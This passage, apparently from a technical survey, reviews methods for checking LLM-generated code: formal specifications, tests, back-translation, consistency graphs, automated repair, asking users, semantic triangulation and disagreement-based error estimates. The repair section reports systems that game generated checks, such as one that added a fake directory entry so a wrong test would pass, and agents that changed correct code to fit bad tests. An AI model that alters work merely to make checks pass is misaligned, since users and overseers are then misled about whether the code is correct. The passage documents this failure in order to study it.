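The results also depend on whether the examples include invalid ones. In the contest problems that Agarwal and colleagues used, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted every valid example for 77% of the problems, but they also rejected every invalid example for only 58% of the problems. An evaluation that used only valid examples would have missed the specifications that were too weak to reject the invalid ones.

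A specification can also be too weak and too strong at once. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model's specification for this method verified without errors, but it was too weak because it accepted any capital letter as the result for a lowercase letter, such as "B" for "a", and any result at all for a capital. Its precondition was also too strong, excluding characters such as "+" that the method handles correctly.

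Agarwal and colleagues also found that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve, in Python, 153 of the 187 problems it had specified wrongly. With such a model, Clover's description-to-specification check would reject many correct programs because the regenerated specification would be wrong. If the model made the same omission in both the original and regenerated specifications, the check would accept a weak specification it should reject.

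### Later uses of reconstruction

Several newer systems keep one of Clover's reconstructions, with changes meant to make it more reliable. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the description from the specification. One model translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and another compares that translation with the requirement.

Amster and colleagues took their Dafny examples from Clover's benchmark. All the wrong specifications in that benchmark, and none of the correct ones, had been edited, so a judge could score well just by noticing edits. To fix this, they added 118 rewritten specifications that Dafny had proved equivalent to the originals. Each score below is the average of the share of faithful specifications accepted and the share of mismatches detected.

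| Method | Score on the Dafny examples |
|---|---|
| One model compares requirement and specification directly | 84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 88.9% |
| Translation by a model that has seen the requirement | 90.1% |
| Blind translation, and the judge also sees the specification | 91.7% |
| Blind translation, and the judge sees only the two English texts | 93.1% |

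The scores in the lower rows differ by little more than the margin of error, but the blind translation with a judge that saw only English also scored best in three other formal languages. The system missed more defects when the translating model could see the requirement, presumably because the translation drifted towards what the requirement asked for. Tests written with access to the program go wrong in a similar way.

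Adding a blind translation does little to help a strong judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 95.6% by direct comparison with the list and 95.3% with a blind translation added. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on mathematical statements in which direct comparison clearly did better. Blind translation is probably most useful when the judge is a weaker or cheaper model.

Amrollahi and colleagues' system translates a sentence into logic, translates the result back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver can then compare the two logical versions exactly, so the comparison doesn't rely on a judgement about English. They tested the system on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using a separate language model to check whether the meaning had changed. It found changes 1.4 to 2.5 times as often in rules that failed the comparison as in those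 that passed. But when the logical versions differ, the system repairs one of the translations and tries again, up to three times, which creates more chances for the versions to match even though the translation is wrong.

Other systems add tests, as Sun and colleagues had suggested for Clover. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* includes statements that should be unprovable if the specification is right. If the verifier proves one, the model has to try again. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four programs whose preconditions were too weak or postconditions too strong.

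*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, which turns English statements about Java methods into executable assertions. Monty combines tests with reconstruction, in which it translates each candidate assertion back into English and compares the result with the original statement clause by clause. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the share of returned assertions that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one dataset.

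Monty also runs the candidates against the program, but it doesn't discard those that fail, because the program itself may be wrong. It keeps the best candidate that the program satisfies and the best one that it violates, then looks for a concrete case where the two differ. For a list-insertion method, that case was inserting a null value. The user decides what should happen in that case, although in the experiments a program with access to the right answer replaced the user.

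## When the artifacts disagree, which one is wrong?

Clover rejects a program when any of its checks fails, but the developer still has to work out what to fix. If a generated program fails a generated test, either could be wrong. A third artifact can help the developer decide between them, because which checks fail depends on where the error is.

### Three artifacts and three checks

We can compare the program, test and formal specification for the largest-element function in pairs on the input [-5, -2, -10]. We assume that each artifact allows only one answer for this input, so two artifacts pass a check only if their answers are equal.

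| What is wrong | Program and test | Test and specification | Program and specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | pass | pass | pass |
| The program starts its maximum at 0 | fail | pass | fail |
| The test expects 0 | fail | fail | pass |
| The specification describes the smallest element | pass | fail | fail |

When exactly one artifact is wrong, the two checks that involve it fail, and the third passes. If all three checks fail, at least two artifacts are wrong, and the pattern doesn't show which one, if any, is right.

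When two artifacts share an error, this reasoning leads a developer to blame the third, correct one. If the program starts at 0 and the test expects 0, they agree with each other but conflict with a correct specification. The table's last row has the same pattern, so a developer who sides with the majority would wrongly change the specification.

When two artifacts agree and the third differs, the chance that the third is wrong depends on how often the other two make the same mistake. Suppose the program, test and specification are each wrong on 10% of tasks. If their errors are independent and two wrong answers match half the time, then when the program and test agree with each other but not with the specification, the specification is wrong about 19 times in 20. If the program and test instead share a mistake on 5% of tasks, the specification is wrong only about two times in three.

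A vacuous specification hides the pattern. If the postcondition requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, it accepts both −2 and 0 for this input. The program that starts at 0 then fails the correct test, but both satisfy the specification, so it can't show which of them is wrong. If each artifact allowed only one answer, a check could never fail alone, so a lone failure is a sign that some artifact allows several answers. On an inexact task, allowing several answers may be correct. For the position of a largest element in [7, 7], the program might return 1 and the test expect 0. The mistake is then in the test, which accepts only one of the two correct positions.

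An earlier version of the program can also serve as the third artifact. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) applies this to generated tests that fail after a program's behaviour changes. If a test also fails on the original program, it is probably malformed. If it passes on the original and runs the changed code, it probably still describes the old behaviour.

The fault may also lie outside the program and the test. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) sorts failures of generated tests into mistakes in the test, gaps in the description, misleading descriptions and environment errors such as a missing network connection. It attributes a failure to the description only in clear cases.

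### Scoring artifacts by their links

*Enhancing Large Language Models in Coding Through Multi-Perspective Self-Consistency* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to hundreds of artifacts at once. CodeT uses generated tests to choose among programs, but this method also scores the tests and specifications. Each artifact is a point in a graph, and links connect artifacts of different kinds that agree. A link has weight 1 if a program passes a test, or if a specification accepts a test's input and expected output. The weight between a program and a specification is the fraction of sampled inputs on which the program satisfies the specification.

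Every point also has a starting score y, based for example on how closely its text resembles other artifacts of the same kind. The method then chooses final scores f that minimise:

α · Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)² + (1 − α) · ½ · Σ (f_i − y_i)²

The first sum runs over the links and penalises differences between the scores of linked points. The weight of the link between points i and j is w_ij. The second sum penalises moving away from the starting scores. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two sums.

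With α = 1/3 the two sums count equally, and setting the derivative to zero gives:

f_i = (y_i + Σ w_ij f_j) / (1 + Σ w_ij)

Each final score is therefore a weighted average of the point's starting score and its neighbours' final scores.

For example, a graph might contain two programs, one specification and two tests. The starting scores for each kind of artifact add up to 1, and the wrong program starts with a slightly higher score than the other program.

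| Point | Linked to | Starting score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A, correct | S, T₁ | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Program B, starts at 0 | T₂ | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Specification S, correct | A, T₁ | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Test T₁, [-5, -2, -10] → −2 | A, S | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Test T₂, [-3, -8] → 0 (wrong) | B | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The starting scores of A, S and T₁ add up to 1.95, and averaging along the links leaves this total unchanged. The equation for A becomes 3f_A = 0.45 + (1.95 − f_A), so f_A = 0.60. For B and T₂ the total is 1.05, so 2f_B = 0.55 + (1.05 − f_B) and f_B ≈ 0.53. The correct program, A, ends with a higher score than the wrong one, B, because the specification raises A's score.

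This result assumes that every input sampled to compare B with S is an array of negative numbers, on which B always violates S. If nine in ten inputs contained a non-negative number, the link between B and S would have weight 0.9, and B would win by 0.59 to 0.58.

The graph also doesn't show which group is correct. If A, S and T₁ shared a misunderstanding and B and T₂ were right, the same links would give the same scores. Huang and colleagues assume that linked artifacts are "either both correct or both incorrect", which is false when a wrong program passes a correct but easy test.

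Their experiments used a version of the formula adjusted for the number of links at each point. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote 200 programs, 50 specifications and 100 tests per problem. CodeT had 500 tests. The table shows the percentage of problems that the top-ranked program solved on three sets of Python problems. CodeContests is by far the hardest set.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
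| One program, no ranking | 68.4 | 66.8 | 2.6 |
| CodeT | 78.1 | 71.9 | 9.9 |
| Graph of all three kinds | 83.4 | 73.2 | 10.1 |
| Graph without specifications | 82.3 | 70.2 | 9.2 |
| Graph without tests | 78.3 | 72.0 | 8.7 |

These gains are now mostly of historical interest, because current models solve such problems far more often in one attempt. But the gains show that even poor artifacts can improve the ranking. Only 46% of the specifications for HumanEval were right, yet including them raised the success rate by about one percentage point. The graph also helped select correct tests. A single generated test was correct 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the top-ranked test. For specifications, the figure rose only to 74%.

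### Repair instead of ranking

Ranking can only choose among existing artifacts. *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, 2024) describes ProofRover, a system that instead revises the program, specification and tests until they are consistent. When a proof fails, ProofRover splits the program and specification into smaller claims. The "hard intent" consists of claims on which the artifacts agree, basic safety conditions such as staying within an array, and anything the user has marked as trusted. A language model may rewrite the remaining claims, the "soft intent", starting with the one that conflicts with the largest number of hard claims. The Dafny verifier checks each revision.

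One task is to find the first odd number in an array. The generated program returns the number's position, or −1 if there is none, but the postcondition requires the returned position to always hold an odd number. The program is consistent with the specification's claim that every earlier element is even, so ProofRover keeps it. It then weakens the postcondition to apply only when the returned position is inside the array.

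Replacing the postcondition with "true" would also make the proof succeed. A test that expects a valid position for [2, 3, 4] rules out that change. Another test, which expects −1 for [2, 2, 4], leads ProofRover to add a postcondition for arrays without odd numbers, a case the original request didn't mention. ProofRover translates the final specification back into English so the user can see the likely intent and correct it.

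Mirchev and colleagues tried ProofRover on 60 generated programs that didn't meet their specifications. Depending on the model and its settings, ProofRover made 22 to 31 of them consistent, compared with 11 to 14 for a simple repair prompt. In another 253 cases, the program met the specification but the tests conflicted with both. ProofRover succeeded in about 30% of these cases and the simple prompt in about 27%.

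They also measured how often the postconditions rejected altered, incorrect outputs. Making programs and specifications consistent raised this rate only from 48% to 51% on average. When ProofRover also made both agree with the tests, the rate rose from 27% to 88%. Most of the improvement in the specifications therefore came from the tests, which the experiment treated as a fixed statement of the user's intent. The measure relies on altering test outputs, so it provides little information about inputs that no test covers.

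If a trusted test is wrong, repair can spread its error. In another version of the odd-number example, a trusted test expects −3, the negative of the array's length, for [2, 2, 4]. ProofRover would change the program to return the negative length and the specification to require it. The user wants this change if the test is right, but if the test is wrong, the change makes two correct artifacts wrong and every check then passes.

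In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), a generated test wrongly required a directory listing to include the directory's own name. The repair added a fake entry to pass the test, which broke a working program. Of the 291 repairs the system kept, 11 improved the program's score on the generated tests but made it do worse on an independent benchmark's checks.

Forbidding changes to the tests isn't necessarily safer. *TDD-Agent* compares both policies on 455 missing functions from eight Python repositories, using the repositories' own tests to judge the results. These percentages show how often the completed function passed:

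| Model | Code only, no generated tests | Code revised, tests frozen | Code and tests revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.1 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 54.1 | 57.4 | 59.3 |

For two of the models, using frozen tests worked slightly worse than having the model review its code without tests. Agents changed the wrong artifact, such as altering correct code to satisfy a bad test, in only 3% to 8% of failures. In most failures, the final code passed the generated tests but not the repository's own. Joint revision can thus improve code, but the resulting agreement between code and tests is weak evidence that the code is correct.

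### Asking the user

When two artifacts reflect different readings of a description, only the user can say which reading is right, but the disagreement can make the question specific. For the earlier request to remove duplicates, someone could ask the user whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], without mentioning any code.

In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) proposed asking users to approve or reject generated tests. Their system, TiCoder, runs many candidate programs on many tests and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly. If five of ten programs pass it, either answer eliminates five. The tests the user approves remain as a partial specification.

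Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this with 15 programmers. Each task offered five programs, at most one of them correct. Each programmer did three tasks, one under each of three conditions. In the first condition, they saw all five programs immediately. In the other two, they first answered two questions, by judging a proposed output in one condition and by supplying the output themselves in the other.

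| Help given | Tasks answered correctly | Average time | Reported mental load, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Judge a proposed output | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supply the output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Neither the differences in time nor the improvement from supplying outputs was statistically significant. One question asked for the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Everyone who was shown the proposed answer, 0, correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it. A wrong answer is harmful because it eliminates every correct program.

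Asking a simulated user one pass-or-fail question raised GPT-4-32k's success rate on MBPP from 67% to 82%. The simulated user never made mistakes, so real users would probably gain less.

Questions about general behaviour may be easier to answer than questions about particular outputs. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a system that finds a condition under which candidate programs behave differently and turns each group of behaviours into a multiple-choice answer. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the result have one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original row?

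In a study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to give outputs for specific inputs. Each question took them about 48 seconds instead of 56, though the difference in time was significant only for tables. Socrates needed between four and six questions per task on average. If errors are independent, someone who answers 88.5% of questions correctly has only a 61% chance of getting four in a row right, and at 64.1% the chance falls to 17%. An interactive system should therefore let users skip questions or change earlier answers.

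Both systems need candidate programs that disagree, but a model may misread the task the same way every time, and then comparing its programs produces no useful question, however many there are. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that models settled on one wrong interpretation in 3% to 32% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers made MBPP descriptions less complete, the rate rose from about 10% to between 23% and 55%.

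*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) creates the disagreement deliberately. A model first lists points the description leaves open. For each one, it writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only on that point, then looks for an input on which their outputs differ. The user picks the right output, and the system keeps the input and output as a "decision pin", which guides later code generation and serves as a test.

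Ordinary generated tests often miss these choices. Mitsui built 40 tasks, each with one known open point, and found that 42.7% of 600 generated test suites had no test that distinguished the two readings. The new method found a distinguishing input for 92.5% of the tasks. The resulting pin captured the intended choice in 85% of tasks with one model and 90% with the other. The study didn't measure how well people choose between the outputs. Listing open points can also create a lot of work. When a model reviewed the requirements, it listed a median of seven points at a time, and only 17% of them concerned the planted one.

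Clarification can also help on larger projects. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), six models wrote requirement documents for whole software repositories, with or without first questioning users, some of whom gave vague answers or changed their minds. Questioning raised the average score for matching the intended requirements from 0.21 to 0.49 out of 1. Even after several rounds of questions, the documents were far from a complete match.

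## Can the task be changed so that errors no longer match?

When a model often makes the same mistake on a task, sampling more programs makes it more likely that some wrong programs will agree. Semantic triangulation, which Dai and colleagues first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026, gives the model a second task that needs a different algorithm. Often the second task is the inverse of the first, finding the inputs that produce a given output. We can't compare the two programs' outputs directly, but we can check whether the second program undoes the first, as it will if both are correct. If the model makes unrelated mistakes on the two tasks, wrong programs will seldom pass this check.

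### Three requirements

Suppose the task is to square an integer. Both 3 and −3 give 9, so the inverse program has to list every integer whose square is the given value. If the program for the original task doubles its input by mistake, it returns 6 for 3. A correct inverse finds no integer whose square is 6, so the check fails. The faulty program would match only an inverse that halves its input, which a model asked for square roots is unlikely to write.

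For a match to be strong evidence, the new task and the relation between the two programs must meet three requirements:

- The new task doesn't lead the model into the matching mistake. Dai and colleagues call such a change of task dissociative.
- The relation is one-to-one, so each behaviour on one task matches exactly one behaviour on the other.
- Correct programs match correct programs. If the program for the new task is right and the relation holds, the original program is right too.

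For squaring, let p be the original program and q(o) the list that the inverse returns for the output o. The relation holds if, for every input i:

- i is on the list q(p(i))
- p gives the same output for every input on that list
- no input is on the lists for two different outputs

Only one behaviour can match a given inverse. If p₁ and p₂ both match q, then i is on q's lists for both p₁(i) and p₂(i). No input can be on the lists for two different outputs, so p₁(i) and p₂(i) must be equal. If q is correct, any p that matches it is also correct, because every number on the list for p(i) has p(i) as its square, and i is on that list.

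Dai and colleagues checked such proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. But a proof about the relation cannot show that a change of task is dissociative, because that depends on which mistakes a particular model makes.

A postcondition may well meet the first requirement, since stating a condition on the answer is a different task from computing it. It fails the second because a loose postcondition accepts several behaviours, as GPT-4o's did for the string problem. On 175 contest problems, 15% of the generated postconditions that accepted at least one program did not distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one. In 36% of those cases, the selection procedure picked an incorrect program.

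### Pairing common errors with rare ones

How often wrong programs match depends on how the errors on the two tasks line up. As before, let π_i be the probability that the model writes a program in class i, and let c be the correct class. Let π′_i be the probability that, on the new task, the model writes the one behaviour that matches class i. Then:

probability that a program is correct, given a match = π_c π′_c / Σ π_i π′_i

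If the second task is the same as the first, π′_i equals π_i and this becomes the earlier formula for two agreeing samples.

In the string problem, GPT-4o wrote a correct program 7% of the time and repeated one mistake 23% of the time. Suppose the other 70% consists of 700 different errors at 0.1% each, and the changed task has the same distribution of correct programs and errors. If the common error on the original task matches a rare error on the new one, two programs, one written for each task, will both make those errors with probability 0.23 × 0.001. Two programs written for the original task will both make the common error with probability 0.23 × 0.23.

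The table varies these assumptions. The pairings are invented, since nobody has measured them for this problem.

| Second task | Probability that a matching program is correct |
|---|---|
| The same task again | 8.4% |
| A new task, where common errors match only rare ones | 81% |
| The same, but only 1% of programs for the new task are correct | 38% |
| The same as the second row, but 5% of programs for the new task have the error that matches the common one | 28% |
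| A new task, where the two common errors match each other | 8.4% |

The principle behind this is the rearrangement inequality. Take a list of numbers, write the same numbers in another order beside it, and add up the products of the pairs. The total is never larger than the sum of the squares, and the gap has a simple form. If σ(i) is the index of the number paired with number i, then:

Σ π_i² − Σ π_i π_σ(i) = ½ Σ (π_i − π_σ(i))²

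The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is large when common errors are paired with rare ones. If two tasks have the same set of error probabilities, false agreement is therefore most frequent when each error is paired with an equally common one, as always happens when one task is sampled twice.

If the new task is harder than the original, fewer programs will solve it and correct matches will be rarer. In the second row of the table, wrong programs match about 46 times less often than in the first. The success rate on the new task could therefore fall by roughly the same factor, to about 0.15%, before a match became no stronger evidence than agreement on the original task. But matches would become too rare to be useful long before that. With 30 programs for each task and a success rate of 7% on both, the chance that both sets contain a correct program is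 79%. If the success rate on the new task is 1%, the chance is only 23%.

### What the theorem assumes

Dai and colleagues prove that there is always a change of task that makes a match better evidence, averaged over tasks, than agreement between two samples. Their proof assumes a deliberately crude language model, which they call a "stochastic parrot". For any description, there is another with a different meaning for which this model writes exactly the same mix of programs.

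The proof replaces each task with another from the group that the model can't tell apart. The mix of programs stays the same, but a different program is now correct, and each error is paired with a different error. If no two errors are equally common, the rearrangement inequality guarantees fewer matches among wrong programs. The simpler version of the theorem also requires the success rate to be the same on all tasks. The general version allows success rates to differ, as long as the paired errors differ more in relative terms.

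The theorem gives limited support for the practical method because it shows that a suitable change of task exists, but not that inversion is one. The proof also requires a model to write the same mix of programs for both tasks, which no model will do here because an inverse program takes different inputs from the original. Although the theorem explains how changing the task could help, experiments have to establish whether a particular change does.

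Triangulation also depends on a model failing, at least some of the time, to carry its mistake over to the new task. A model that consistently misunderstands the task, and is skilled enough to program that misunderstanding in both directions, would produce wrong programs that match. Better models might therefore make fewer mistakes but carry more of them over.

### Tasks with several right answers

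An inexact task has several correct outputs because its description leaves out details the user doesn't care about. An ambiguous description allows a reading the user didn't intend. For example, "Find three distinct elements that sum to zero" could mean three different positions in the list or three different values. Dai and colleagues allow for inexact descriptions but not ambiguous ones. They suspect most requests for code are inexact. For instance, someone who wants a script to extract all customers from a file may not say in what order.

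Plurality voting handles inexact tasks badly because correct programs split their votes, and inversion alone doesn't solve this. Suppose a task accepts either i + 1 or i + 2 as the answer for i. One correct program always returns i + 1, and a correct inverse lists both o − 1 and o − 2 for the output o. For the input 1, the program returns 2, and the inverse of 2 lists 0 and 1. The relation then requires the program to return 2 for the input 0, but the program returns 1, so the program and the inverse don't match even though both are correct.

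Dai and colleagues get around this with an enumerator, a program that returns every acceptable answer for an input. Here a correct enumerator lists both i + 1 and i + 2. An enumerator matches the inverse if o is on the enumerator's list for i exactly when i is on the inverse's list for o. One that left out i + 2 would fail, because the inverse lists 0 as an input for 2 but the enumerator doesn't list 2 as an answer for 0. An ordinary program then passes if its answer is always on the list of an enumerator that has matched an inverse.

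The string problem is inexact too. A program must fill the question marks in s so that the letters of t appear in order. If s is "a?" and t is "a", any of the 26 letters can replace the question mark. If s is "a?" and t is "ab", the only answer is "ab", but a program with GPT-4o's common mistake reports that there is none. It doesn't move past the "a" in t when it reads the "a" in s, so it fills the question mark with another "a", and "aa" doesn't contain the letters of "ab" in order.

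The contest supplies many pairs of strings at once. The method therefore reduces the problem to a single pair, and separately checks that a program treats each pair in a longer list the same way it would treat that pair alone. It then proceeds in four steps:

1. **Enumerate the answers.** GPT-4o writes programs that return every acceptable filling of s, or "NO" if there is none. One correct program tries all 26 letters for each question mark and keeps the strings that contain t. For "a?" and "ab" it should return only "ab".
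2. **Invert one argument.** Far too many pairs of s and t lead to the same answer for a program to list them all. The inverse program therefore receives s along with the answer, and lists every t that fits. For "a?" and the answer "ab", these are "a", "b" and "ab". For "a?" and the answer "NO", they are the 650 two-letter strings that don't begin with "a".
3. **Compare.** An enumerator that made the common mistake would return "NO" for "a?" and "ab". A correct inverse doesn't list "ab" under "NO", so the two don't match.
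4. **Select.** The method runs the ordinary programs and keeps those whose answers are always on the matched enumerator's list. The common error's "NO" isn't on it.

Neither the enumerator nor the inverse chooses letters while moving through t, which is the step that the common mistake gets wrong. Both are hopelessly slow for the contest's strings of up to 200,000 letters, but they only have to judge faster programs on short ones. (Dai and colleagues treat one existing technique, checking a fast program against a slow exhaustive one, as a special case of triangulation.)

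The inverse is needed, even though the last step doesn't use it, because nothing else rules out an enumerator that lists too much. An enumerator that listed every possible string would accept every program, much as a vacuous specification does.

### Results on contest problems

Dai and colleagues built the method into a tool for Python called Just-Tri-It and tested it with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 175 LiveCodeBench problems published between February and April 2025, all with one correct output per input. They added 31 inexact problems from CodeElo, another contest set, and wrote programs by hand to judge the answers. They drew 30 samples, grouped matching programs as CodeT does, and had the tool return nothing if no match succeeded.

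The tool tests the relation on inputs that a model generates, because proving it would seldom be feasible. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which models verified only 15% of correct Python solutions, on a much easier benchmark. Some lists are infinite or too long to produce, so a program may return part of a list and mark it as incomplete. The tool assumes that the missing entries would match, but rejects a match if more than a third of the entries depend on this assumption.

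In the experiment, a program was more likely to be correct if it showed any kind of agreement, and triangulation raised the likelihood most. Its average gain over the strongest alternative was 24% in one version of the paper, while another version reports a gain of 16% over the baselines. With GPT-4o, the strongest alternative was a generated postcondition. Triangulation's advantage was smaller with the other two models, perhaps because their mistakes carry over to the new task more often or because they left less room for improvement.

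Superficial changes to the task, such as translating the description into Chinese or shifting something in it by one, gave results that didn't differ significantly from plurality voting. Rewording leaves the algorithm the same, so the new task has to call for a different one.

The experimenters also compared triangulation with cautious voting, which returns a program only if at least half of the samples behave the same way. On LiveCodeBench, the programs that triangulation returned were correct 7% or 8% more often, depending on the version of the paper. With GPT-4o, triangulation also solved several problems on which cautious voting returned nothing.

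The difference was larger on the inexact problems, where triangulation's answers were correct 14% more often on average. GPT-4o solved these problems in only about one sample in ten. On one of them, the string problem, the tool found the correct program even though GPT-4o wrote it only 7% of the time. This is the best evidence that triangulation can pick out a correct minority, though the average gain is a rough estimate because there were only 31 problems.

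Dai and colleagues tested whether the one-to-one requirement matters by removing the parts of each relation that enforce it and rerunning the benchmarks. The probability that a matching program was correct fell by 23% on average, and the accuracy of the returned programs fell by 16%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the strict comparison, and a different second task is not enough by itself. In a separate count with GPT-4o, the inverse that returns a list of inputs produced the most correct selections, but every variant solved at least one problem that the others didn't.

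The remaining failures had these causes:

| Cause | Share of failures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model couldn't solve the new task | 51% | Correct program missed |
| Rewriting the description lost information | 15% | Correct program missed |
| The programs for both tasks had matching errors | 17% | Wrong program returned |
| The test inputs were too weak | 15% | Wrong program returned |
| A wrong program matched a solution to a wrongly rewritten task | 2% | Wrong program returned |

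Two-thirds of the failures were missed opportunities, which are less dangerous than false agreements. In one, the original problem was to find the maximum value at any time, but the rewritten version specified only "the maximum value", which the model took to mean the maximum at the end.

The errors often matched because the model solved the inverse task by trying every candidate input, running its own solution to the original task on each, and listing those that gave the right output. Such an inverse matches whatever that solution does, including its mistakes. When the task is squaring, for example, a program that doubles its input would pass if the inverse called a function with the same fault. Dai and colleagues suggest looking for inverses whose code resembles the original program, but they didn't test this.

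Triangulation took about 2.5 times as long as plurality voting and used 4.9 times as many tokens. The experiments don't show whether using some of that extra compute to run a better model would help more. All three models are well behind current ones, so the size of the gain today is also uncertain.

### Where the method stops working

The largest cause of failure relates to the assumption that the new task is no harder than the original. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) found that language models have great difficulty inverting code, and that neither larger models nor repeated self-criticism solved the problem. Writing an inverse from a plain description may be easier than inverting existing code, so the finding may not fully apply here, but it makes the 51% figure less surprising. Harder tasks mostly cause the tool to return nothing, but they also weaken the matches that remain,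 as the 38% row in the earlier table shows.

An ambiguous description is a more serious problem, because it can cause false agreement. Suppose a user who asks for duplicates to be removed wants to keep one copy of each number, but the model's program deletes every number that occurs twice. An inverse program based on the same misreading lists [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] among the inputs that give [1, 3, 4], so the two programs agree even though their algorithms differ. A model also writes the description of the new task, and could turn an unclear request into a clear but wrong one. Richter and Papadakis found that models often settle on a single wrong interpretation, which suggests that such errors would occur outside carefully worded contest problems.

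Triangulation also treats programs as pure functions, whose output depends only on their input. A booking system doesn't fit this model, since the same request may succeed now and fail a minute later because someone else has taken the seat. Dai and colleagues propose comparing whole sequences of requests, side effects and changes of state, but leave this to future work.

Even for pure functions, some inverses are impractical. Infinitely many arrays have 10 as their largest element, so an inverse of the largest-element function could return only a sample of them. A yes-or-no function has only two outputs, and each may have infinitely many inputs. For optimisation problems, it is often unclear how to invert an answer that is valid but not the best.

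Inverting only one argument sometimes helps. For a program that finds the length of the shortest path between two points in a network, a full inverse would have to construct networks. A partial inverse takes the network and a length, and lists the pairs of points that far apart. This isn't possible for the largest-element function, which has only one argument.

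## Can shared errors be measured when no correct answer is known?

The earlier experiments measured error correlations and joint failure rates by comparing answers with references known to be correct. A developer who has only generated artifacts has no such references. Disagreement proves that something is wrong, and contradictions can prove that two models share an error. But consistent shared errors look the same as correct answers, so nobody can set a useful upper limit on how often they occur without further assumptions.

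### What disagreement proves

If two programs return different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, unless the task is inexact and allows both outputs. Let e be the probability that a randomly sampled program is wrong on a random input, and d the probability that two separately sampled programs differ on it. Every difference requires at least one error, so:

d ≤ 2e, and therefore e ≥ d/2

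If two programs differ on 10% of inputs, the average error rate is at least 5%.

The gap between this bound and the true error rate depends on how often the model repeats a mistake. Suppose a fraction q of a model's largest-element programs start the maximum at 0 and the rest are correct. On an array of negative numbers, the error rate is q and two programs differ with probability 2q(1 − q), so the bound is half of that, q(1 − q). If 10% of programs have the mistake, the bound is 9%, close to the true error rate. If 90% have it, the bound is still 9%, because the programs split in the same proportions and the outputs don't show which group is correct. If all of them have it, the programs never differ and the bound is zero.

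The bound can't exceed 50% either, even on a task that a model almost always fails. Counting groups of matching programs sometimes gives a tighter bound. In the string problem from earlier, the largest group contained 23% of GPT-4o's programs. At most one group can be correct, so at least 77% of the programs were wrong. If the programs outside the two known groups all differed from one another, the disagreement rate alone would prove only that at least 47% were wrong.

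### Incoherence

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, call the disagreement rate d a model's "incoherence" on a task. They tested 16 models on 590 short Python tasks from MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task. They made 1,000 inputs for each task by randomly altering the benchmark's test inputs. On each input, they compared two programs picked at random from the ten. They used the benchmark's reference program to measure the true error rate.

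| Average over 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30.1% | 10.5% |
| Disagreement rate | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| Error rate that the disagreement proves | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Share of tasks with errors that also showed disagreement | 69% | 66% |
| Error rate on tasks without disagreement | 18.7% | 4.7% |

The paper's abstract describes the fourth row as identifying about two-thirds of incorrect programs, but the figures are for tasks, not programs. Disagreement shows that at least one program for the task is wrong, but not which one. The proven error rate is only a fifth of the true rate on MBPP and about a quarter on HumanEval. Some of the measured error may be spurious because, as Valentin and colleagues acknowledge, descriptions can be ambiguous and reference programs can be wrong.

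Sampling more programs helped more than trying more inputs. On MBPP, two GPT-4o programs per task revealed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. Increasing the inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised the rate only from 68% to 74%. Making the model's choice of words more random raised the rate from 54% to 81%, though the randomness may also have introduced some of the errors it helped find.

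Detection varied widely between models, according to the extended version of the paper, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025). Llama 3.1 8B, the least accurate model, showed disagreement on more than 90% of the tasks where it made errors. For Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the lowest error rate on HumanEval, the figures were 40% on MBPP and 28% on HumanEval. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek's R1 was almost as accurate on HumanEval and showed disagreement on 75% of the tasks where it made errors. When a model writes much the same program every time, this method has little disagreement to detect.

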